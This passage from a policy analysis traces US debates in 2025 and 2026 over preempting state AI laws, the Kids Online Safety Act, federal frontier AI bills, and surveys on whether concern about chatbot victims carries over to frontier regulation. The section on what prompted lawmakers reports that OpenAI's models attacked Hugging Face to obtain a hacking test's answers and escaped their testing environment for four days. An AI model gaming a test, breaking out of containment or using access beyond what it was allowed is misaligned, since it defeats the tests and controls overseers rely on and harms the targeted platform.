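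The framework contained no federal rule on frontier models to replace the state ones. It recommended that security agencies gain the expertise to understand such models and plan for national security concerns, but it did not require developers to test, report or disclose anything. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* contrasts this with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It suggests that the administration chose the framework's topics to divide the loose coalition worried about AI, offering something to Republicans who care about children and little to Democrats or AI safety groups.

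Blackburn had published her own draft two days earlier. It included the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, a duty of care for chatbot developers, a ban on AI companions for minors, and reporting requirements for frontier models. It would have let states keep any child safety law stronger than the federal one. Like Fiefia's bill in Utah, the draft combined victims' causes with a frontier measure.

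### What Blackburn and the White House discussed in June

Three months later Blackburn was negotiating a different package with the White House. In Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, her spokesperson said it would include AI preemption, the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The spokesperson denied that it would be "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety. Other reports also listed the App Store Accountability Act, which would give app stores more responsibility for children's safety.

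The Next Web described the offer as a three-year block on state AI laws. It drew on reporting by Axios, which gave that period only for a separate draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also gives three years as the period in the House draft, so it is doubtful that Blackburn and the White House had agreed on that period.

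The table compares the successive plans.

| Plan | State AI laws at risk | State children's laws | Federal frontier rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most of them, for ten years | No exception | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any the administration opposes, through lawsuits and funding | Exempt from the proposal to Congress | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on development, misuse by third parties and lawful uses of AI | Only "generally applicable" laws clearly safe | No duties on developers |
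| June 2026 talks | Some, with the scope unsettled | In dispute | None in the reported terms |

Frontier developers would have gained relief from state rules without accepting federal ones. Trump had signed another executive order the week before, but the frontier model testing it provided for was voluntary.

The Kids Online Safety Act, the children's safety part of the trade, covers social media, online games, messaging and video streaming. It would make those platforms limit addictive features and, in the Senate version, take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors. It is largely a law about social media, which Lori Schott blames for her daughter's death, and would do much less about companion chatbots. For families who had lost children after conversations with a chatbot, the trade could have meant that Congress overrode state chatbot laws in return for a social media law.

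### How child-safety groups responded

In the second week of June, the White House briefed several organisations, most of them conservative. They included the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and RAINN, which supports victims of sexual violence. Officials met Apple, Meta, Google and xAI separately, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.

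*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the officials presented five points, according to people familiar with the meeting. Two of the points would preempt state laws that conflicted with the new federal ones, all state social media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and that the administration had no position on these proposals.

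The groups largely trusted Blackburn, but several waited to see the text before endorsing it. Some wanted the GUARD Act in the package. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption must be "scoped" to the protections the federal law provides. He would oppose a bill that overrode more than it protected.

Cochrane's rule would protect SB 53 as well as state chatbot laws. Under it, the package could not justify overriding a state's frontier law, because it had no frontier provisions. But Cochrane was speaking about children, and a principle about federal power can protect frontier measures even if no one has come to fear a catastrophe.

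The advocates became more suspicious when Meta dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in mid-June. Meta reportedly did so because of the preemption provision and the rule for app stores, which could shift some liability to Apple and Google. One advocate who had worked on the Act told Mitchell that Meta's acceptance suggested "a KOSA that I wouldn't want". The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* reproduces a statement in which Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes the Act, also presented Meta's support as proof that the bill would not hold large companies to account.

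A mother whose child died by suicide after using social media said the White House had left parents like her out of its conversations, which she called "devastating." These parents' testimony had made the children's safety law politically valuable, and the administration was now offering that law in exchange for a block on state AI laws.

### Why the talks ran into trouble

By late June the negotiations faced at least three obstacles, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. Children's groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, White House factions disagreed about how much to preempt, and the House and Senate had very different positions on the Kids Online Safety Act.

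Democrats who had championed the Act refused the trade. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," Richard Blumenthal said. Cantwell said the children's bill didn't need to be tied to "bad AI policy" (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, had warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights.

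Congress also had little time to pass a deal, with few working weeks left before the November elections. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, preferred to wait for a stronger bargaining position afterwards. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and wanted a victory, but her earlier withdrawal from the moratorium deal had damaged her relations with Cruz, whose committee would handle much of the package. According to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, Cruz said on 21 July that he intended to take up a Blackburn children's bill with narrow preemption of state AI laws if she introduced one, and that he expected to support it.

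Meanwhile, parts of the proposed deal were advancing separately. The NO FAKES Act left committee in June. In August the Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act but postponed a larger AI framework until after the summer recess. Each separate vote made it slightly harder to present these bills as a reward for accepting preemption.

### The Kids Online Safety Act in the House and Senate

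The House had combined its version with about a dozen other measures in a package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee had passed the package in March with only Republican votes. In June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, reached a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that added privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. The final text also dropped a clause telling platforms to consider technical feasibility in their policies for reducing harm, the kind of wording that Colorado's parents had fought.

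Bereaved parents helped bring about the change on state laws. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reports that parents of children who died after online bullying, sexual extortion or exposure to eating disorder content played a pivotal role in the negotiations. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David died by suicide after cyberbullying, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times in four years to meet lawmakers. She said the campaign had "never been in this good a position".

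The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. It would require parental controls for AI chatbots and other services, but left out preemption of state AI laws (Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*). Fifteen children's and medical groups supported it, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

Lawmakers still disputed whether the compromise protected the states. Cantwell said its wording would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California. Pallone said it was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could enforce stronger laws, including a duty of care (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026)). Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that wants the stronger Senate bill, thought the argument over preemption was settled and the duty of care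 was the main remaining problem. House leaders opposed that duty because they thought it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

Parents attended the Senate committee's voice vote in August, and one senator proposed that they stand and say their children's names, CT Mirror reported. The Act still needed time on the Senate floor and an agreement with the House. It does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December 2026.

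The Hawley and Durbin bill in the defence package had better prospects. The DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up. Mollenkamp reported that Paris Hilton joined advocates in November to press for a vote.

Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith expects that this could lead to a federal AI standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Negotiations could again include children's bills, and perhaps frontier rules too.

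### Victims' causes as bargaining items

The case for a trade is stronger than its critics admit. The Kids Online Safety Act was introduced in 2022 and still isn't law. Sympathy got it through the Senate once but didn't overcome opposition from House leaders. White House support might have, and parents who have waited years could reasonably accept some preemption in return, provided they kept the state laws and lawsuits that mattered to them.

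The terms were much worse for people worried about catastrophe, who would have lost the country's only binding laws on frontier AI with no replacement. This redirection would have been more damaging than the kind Leicht described, because concern about children would have helped remove frontier measures that already existed.

The trade was offered because children's safety is so popular. Axios judged in June that no serious attempt at preemption would have a chance without children's measures. Anyone with an unpopular proposal can benefit from tying it to a cause that most legislators want to vote for, and the cause's original supporters don't control who does this. Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025. A year later she was leading the talks on a trade, and many of the same families had hopes for her bill.

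The trade had not gone through by December 2026, partly because the people it was meant to satisfy resisted it. Children's groups distrusted broad preemption, and parents helped persuade the House to let states go further. Their resistance also benefited state laws on frontier AI, as it had in 2025.

The alliance may be partly due to how much the administration asked for. The points presented in June reportedly covered state age checks and chatbot laws, which gave children's advocates their own reasons to object. Golin's satisfaction with the House compromise suggests that some advocates would stop fighting preemption once children's laws were safe. An offer to leave all of those laws alone and override only laws like SB 53 would put more strain on the alliance, but the White House does not appear to have made one by December 2026.

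## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026 and where their support came from

The cases so far started with people AI had hurt and followed their cause towards a law. This section works backwards from the frontier bills in Congress. If concern about present-day harm had carried over to these bills, some trace of the victims should appear in the bills' wording, the sponsors' statements or reporting on why lawmakers acted.

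### What the bills would do

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Developers must take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model | Still without a vote a year later |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits; a three-year block on state laws about AI development | Sponsors developed its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
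| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Stronger audits; emergency power to suspend a model | In House committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; preemption of state AI laws | Talks stalled before the election |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, 2026 | Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat | An AI safety board | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

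None of the five appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require testing of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves). A company that released a model without cooperating would have to pay at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated could still release a model that did badly, because the bill does not require models to pass the tests. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The testing programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

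The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government more power over dangerous models by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, whereas California's three bills of 2025 had all lost their outside audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also be assessed by private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. This is similar to the licensed private regulators that Leicht had leaned towards for persuasive chatbots, but applied to catastrophic risk.

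The Act would do little for a bereaved family, because it sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53.

The senators had published no text, so what is known of the Senate draft comes from aides and others close to the talks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Campaigners for children had also asked for a duty of care, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the senators took the idea from them. SB 1047 had already proposed requiring developers to take reasonable care against critical harm.

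### What prompted lawmakers to act

The events behind the 2026 bills began in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a sharp change among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Bullock also notes that Trahan gave Mythos as a reason for backing the June draft.

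In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, according to Semafor. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors introduced the bill the same week. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam spoke of "a four-alarm fire". None of the six mentioned chatbots or children in the statements accompanying *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

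The attack also led to a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by his office, Lieu said that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days and that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

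Then, in September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could pose an existential risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) credits the warnings with reviving older bills and starting new bipartisan efforts within a week. Company heads had added to the pressure. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

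The sponsors also cited jobs more often than chatbots as a reason for their bills. Trahan presented the June draft as a response to threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", and *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists effects on workers as one of the draft's three main subjects. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts a significant erosion of healthy labour markets as an "adverse AI incident", alongside loss of control and weaponisation. The July statements for the FRONTIER Act, however, dealt with catastrophic risk, uniform rules and American leadership, and did not mention job losses.

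The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of frontier measures some of what the parents had given supporters of chatbot laws. It had already happened, it had an identifiable target, and a particular company had to answer for it. No one is reported to have been hurt, but lawmakers no longer had to rely on a hypothetical disaster. That weakens the argument that frontier measures need to rely on victims from other causes. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment", and the agents' escape in July came closer to that moment for frontier AI than any family's testimony had.

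The alarm still did not produce a law. Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, at the height of the alarm.

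### Josh Hawley's two causes

Hawley's record is the strongest case in Congress for concern about present-day harm carrying over to catastrophic risk. He chaired the parents' hearing on 16 September 2025. Thirteen days later, he and Blumenthal, who had also questioned the parents, introduced the risk evaluation bill. Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill, the same week, according to the magazine Reason. The GUARD Act on children and chatbots followed in October.

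Blumenthal's statement for the risk evaluation bill may echo the hearing. He accused AI companies of having "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public" and of neglecting basic testing. Matthew Raine had said much the same about GPT-4o. But Blumenthal also listed threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, while Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labour protections. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, includes no reference to the families by either senator.

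The bill's text does not mention children or chatbots either, but its definition of losing control includes any case in which an AI system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide against its developer's instructions would fit this definition. The government's testers could therefore study the failure that the Raines allege, if the model were large enough to be covered. This is probably a side effect of broad drafting, since harm to an individual user is not among the incidents that testers must look for under the bill.

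There are also good reasons to think Hawley would have introduced the bill without the hearing. He and Blumenthal had backed a general framework for AI guardrails in the previous Congress, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). In July 2025, before the Raines sued OpenAI, the two senators introduced a bill to protect people whose copyrighted work AI companies had used for training. Hawley's bills for artists, children and the wider public all restrict the same companies. As with the actors who supported SB 1047, a common opponent explains this combination of causes at least as well as one concern leading to another. The hearing may have influenced the timing, but no public statement settles whether it did.

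A year later, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the risk evaluation bill. In the passages of their letter that Solender quotes, they said "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger. Hawley also opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. He sent Altman 16 questions about it, IAPP reported. Raine had wanted Altman to testify about whether GPT-4o was safe for people like his son. Senators choose arguments they expect to persuade their colleagues, so the letter is imperfect evidence of what Hawley himself cares about. But it suggests that he and Blumenthal thought an attack on a company's computers would persuade the leadership more than the deaths would.

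The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, but the risk evaluation bill was still waiting for a vote in September 2026. Sympathy for children probably explains part of the difference, but the bills also went to different committees. Hawley chairs a Judiciary subcommittee, while the risk evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was negotiating his own frontier bill.

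### Senators who worked on both kinds of bill

Like Hawley and Blumenthal, Cruz and Klobuchar worked on both present-day AI harms and frontier AI. They sponsored the Take It Down Act, and Cruz also co-wrote the CHATBOT Act. Both then negotiated the Senate's frontier draft with Thune. Leadership on the two issues was more separate in the House, where Guthrie and Pallone negotiated the children's package while Obernolte and Trahan wrote the frontier bill. However, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Guthrie chairs (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

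This overlap is weak evidence about causes. Cruz's committee handles both children's online safety and AI, so he would have been involved in both whatever he thought of the victims. The Senate draft builds on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, well before the parents' hearing.

Cruz's objections also make it hard to argue that victims won him over. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected when Warner tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. The next day, Cruz stopped Blackburn's bill on deepfake lawsuits. His work for Elliston Berry had not led him to reliably support other deepfake victims' demands or to support every frontier measure.

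Better evidence would be a lawmaker citing the victims' experience as a reason to regulate frontier models. The closest example is a letter from Katie Britt and Brian Schatz seeking information about the safety of AI models. Britt had questioned the parents at the hearing, and Schatz is Cruz's partner on the CHATBOT Act. The senators wrote that such information helps outside evaluators assess a model's risks. In announcing the letter, Britt's office recalled her asking how many more parents would have to tell the Judiciary Committee about losing a child before Congress acted. The announcement therefore mentions both the parents' testimony and a demand for openness about models. But her question appears in a passage about her record on children, and asking for information is a much smaller step than requiring audits.

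Adam Schiff, by contrast, knew the Raines' case well and had sent Raine written questions after the hearing, but he signed a frontier appeal based on a cyber incident. In August 2026, he and four other Democratic senators called for clear rules on frontier models. In their letter, published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, they gave the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment as a dramatic example of the risk.

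Blackburn's March 2026 draft combined the two causes most directly, but the package she was negotiating by June reportedly left out the frontier rules.

### The letter from 203 state legislators

Opponents of the Great American AI Act used the victims' cause against it, though it contained frontier rules. The draft would have required large developers to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, described the federal duties as raising the leading state rules to a national standard.

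On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the block on state laws. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited harm to children, workers, artists, families and consumers. They wrote that parents were struggling to protect children from chatbots that "recommend violence and self-harm" and that creators faced the theft of their work. They mentioned new cyber risks to consumers but not weapons, loss of control or mass casualties, and did not discuss the draft's audits.

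The signatories included people at the centre of the state cases:

- Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's vetoed AB 1064
- Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286
- Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act
- Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, whose teenage son died by suicide after online sexual extortion

Fiefia and Bores objected to losing the power to write more frontier rules, not to such rules in general, since they had written some. Others may have signed only to protect children or artists, and the letter gave them no reason to think about catastrophe.

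The legislators were partly wrong to write that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", because it contained replacement rules for frontier safety. Their claim was largely true of state laws on training data, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

The draft left states free to regulate the use of AI, so whether it threatened laws protecting children depended on where development ends and use begins. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* concluded that California's chatbot and deepfake laws would survive. SB 243 supports that view, since it places its duties on companies that operate chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) counters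 that development and use can't be separated in practice, because developers do the core safety work while they build and adjust a model. This objection has some force, since a version of AB 1064 would have barred developers from training certain products on children's personal information, and a court could easily have called that a rule on development. The draft was therefore a bigger threat to the laws that children's campaigners might win next than to the weak ones they already had.

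Groups that mainly campaign on advanced AI made similar arguments. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, partly because the states had done more on child safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners, including Encode, gathered thousands of petitions against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. So someone who worried only about catastrophe could also have opposed the draft.

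Concern about victims gave legislators a popular reason to resist a bill that combined federal frontier rules with preemption of state law. This was not redirection in Leicht's sense, because nobody was offering a narrow fix instead. If the resistance had killed the bill, the harm to frontier safety would have depended on what the states did with the power they kept.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats children's laws

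The sponsors changed the bill instead. The version they introduced five weeks after the letter blocks states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to it, and the reporting of safety incidents. States could still enforce laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on self-harm, sexual content, age checks and parental controls.

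This exemption for children's laws is the clearest sign of the victims' influence in any of the federal frontier bills. It removes a reason to oppose the frontier rules but does not strengthen them. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the sponsors limited preemption to the subjects the bill regulates. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies had asked for the same principle during the June talks with the White House.

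The protests probably helped bring about the change. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. In an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had criticised the June version, welcomed the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions. It is unclear how much the legislators' letter contributed compared with the petitions, the advertisements and the criticism from specialists such as Bullock.

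The new version has a drawback for people worried about catastrophe. The June draft would have stopped blocking state laws after three years, but the FRONTIER Act's section on state laws sets no end date, though some later press accounts still gave three years. The Act would leave children's laws alone and permanently displace much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, so children's advocates would have little reason of their own to defend those two laws. It would replace the displaced requirements with stronger federal rules, which the White House's June offer did not do. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

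Whether the exchange is a good one depends largely on enforcement, and much of that would be up to the commerce secretary, who would decide when to issue emergency orders. In 2026, the secretary served a president who had called the danger a hoax.

### The cancelled Commerce Committee markup

One event in the Senate looks like the competition for attention that Leicht feared. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In early August the committee approved children's bills instead. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the frontier talks continued into the autumn without a published bill and were at a standstill by 29 September.

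Children's bills therefore took a place on the calendar that AI legislation might have used, but this probably did not stop a frontier bill. Cruz was still saying in late September that the two parties had not agreed on a text, so an August session could hardly have approved one with bipartisan support. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how far to override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Cruz may also have found child safety a convenient reason to postpone a session that would have gone badly.

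The senators had another chance to agree after the cancelled session, so the delay may have mattered less than it otherwise would have. Pressure for a frontier law was strongest in September, after the committee had finished with the children's bills, and the senators still failed to agree.

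## What surveys and experiments say about concern carrying over

A randomized experiment can show whether hearing about a victim changes what a person wants done about frontier AI. Researchers give a victim's story to some people, chosen at random, give the rest something else to read, and compare what the two groups want afterwards. Bills, votes and letters can't show this, because nobody knows what the same people would have wanted if they hadn't heard about the victim. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind that measures support for regulating frontier AI. Existing studies test parts of this question, such as which warnings people find most compelling and whether worry about one AI danger reduces worry about another.

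### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

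Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale many would give every message a high mark.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Each of the 1,063 people saw 60 messages, so every message appeared about 3,540 times. The figures in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

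| Message | Times shown | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,500 | 1,300 | 600 | (1,300 − 600) ÷ 3,500 = +0.20 |
| Mental health | 3,500 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Extinction | 3,500 | 600 | 1,300 | (600 − 1,300) ÷ 3,500 = −0.20 |

These scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are as a group. A message with a negative score might still persuade many people, and the top message might persuade few. A score of zero can mean either that nobody notices a message or that equal numbers of people love and hate it.

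In the real results, jobs had the highest average score and children came next. The three messages about children had closer scores than those on any other theme, so the subject seems to have mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often chose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. In Trippenbach and colleagues' demographic breakdown, existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it was the worst in every group.

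Concern about children went well beyond parents of young children. The theme ranked second among people without children, and people aged 65 and over with adult children responded to it especially strongly.

In this study, messages about weapons outscored those about mental health, even though an AI-assisted biological attack is a catastrophic risk. This complicates the usual summary of the study, that people care about present-day harms and ignore catastrophe. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the scores. Even so, the public seems to respond better to a specific catastrophe than to extinction in general.

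In focus groups, people cared about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. When they talked about children, they repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as the worst that could happen. This gives some support to the belief that named victims make AI a public issue.

However, the message closest to a victim's story did badly. In a single sentence, an unnamed speaker described an AI therapist that had made them doubt what was real, and this message lowered the average for mental health. Plain warnings about jobs and children worked better than vivid storytelling. The result suggests that a personal story is not persuasive just because it is personal, but one anonymous sentence is very different from Matthew Raine's testimony, so this is little evidence about the effect of bereaved parents' stories.

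The test measured which message people preferred. The researchers did not ask about any policy, so the test did not measure whether concern about children raises support for frontier measures. Someone could choose a message about children every time and want nothing beyond age checks. People who find a message compelling in a survey often do nothing about it, too.

The researchers have an interest in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a communications agency and a think tank. The researchers say that warnings of extinction moved them to act. Their ranking is more credible because it went against the message that had persuaded them. The same background is a reason for more caution about their strategy of mobilising people over everyday harms and then steering the pressure towards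 broader rules.

Like other supporters of carry-over, they argue that regulators could later use the rules won after chatbot deaths against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and accept that a campaign might get no further than age restrictions or might provoke an industry backlash. The message test offers no evidence on any of these steps.

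### What people searched for in August 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to other terms and dates. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times between 2021 and September 2025. The peaks came in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news of the deaths of a Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, respectively.

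Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero on the same scale until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicide. They had not risen comparably after the May 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads warned of extinction, or after the international safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI extinction" also had a small peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the increased interest in the suicides.

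This is where the paper comes closest to evidence of carry-over, since the public searched for regulation after a death but had not done so after expert warnings. But the rise may have come from people looking for news stories about regulation, which were common because politicians were threatening the AI companies in the same weeks. Google Trends also does not show whether the same people searched for both terms, or whether those interested in regulation had frontier models in mind.

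The two earlier deaths also count against this reading, because news of them increased searches for "AI suicide" without a similar increase in searches for regulation. August 2025 may have been different because of the lawsuit against the best-known AI company and the response of politicians, more than because of the death itself. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting mobilisation.

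### From concern to action

A trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, came closer to measuring what people would do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the group randomly assigned material on different AI harms to 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act. The group had registered its plan in advance. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are positions on a scale, not percentages of people.

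By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants were also more willing to act on current harms and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

However, The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in the group's research. If both accounts are accurate, the danger that worries people most is not the one they are most willing to act on. A poll showing that parents fear chatbots, or that voters fear AI weapons, would then be weak evidence of what either group will campaign for.

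It is unclear from the trial where harm to children would rank. The forum essay argues that harm to relationships would have scored much higher if the material had been about children, and notes that anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers during the week of the Grok scandal. The prediction is plausible given the American results, but it is a guess. The answers also suggest that such rankings change with the news.

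Signing a petition is better evidence than picking a message, but a signature on a general petition for AI regulation could reflect support for chatbot rules or for frontier measures. Like the Seismic Foundation, Social Change Lab was working for campaigners. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that advocates could use immediately and aimed to turn "passive concern into active participation".

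People can also come to worry about catastrophe without hearing of a victim. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on existential risk from AI, which included a two-sided discussion. The median estimate of the risk if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most.

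There is little reason to expect the same effect in the general public, because the audience had chosen to attend and already put the risk at even odds, and there was no comparison group. Still, the result fits poorly with the theory that people instinctively shut out talk of their own deaths. Trippenbach and colleagues offer that theory as one reason why extinction messages fail, but they admit that no one has tested it directly for AI. A full talk may give people more time to get past their first reaction than a sentence in an online survey does.

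### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement have long made the opposite charge to Leicht's, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this "distraction argument" step by step and found no evidence for one of its main premises, that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the dispute.

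Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, put the charge to an experimental test. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- In February, 3,000 Americans took part.
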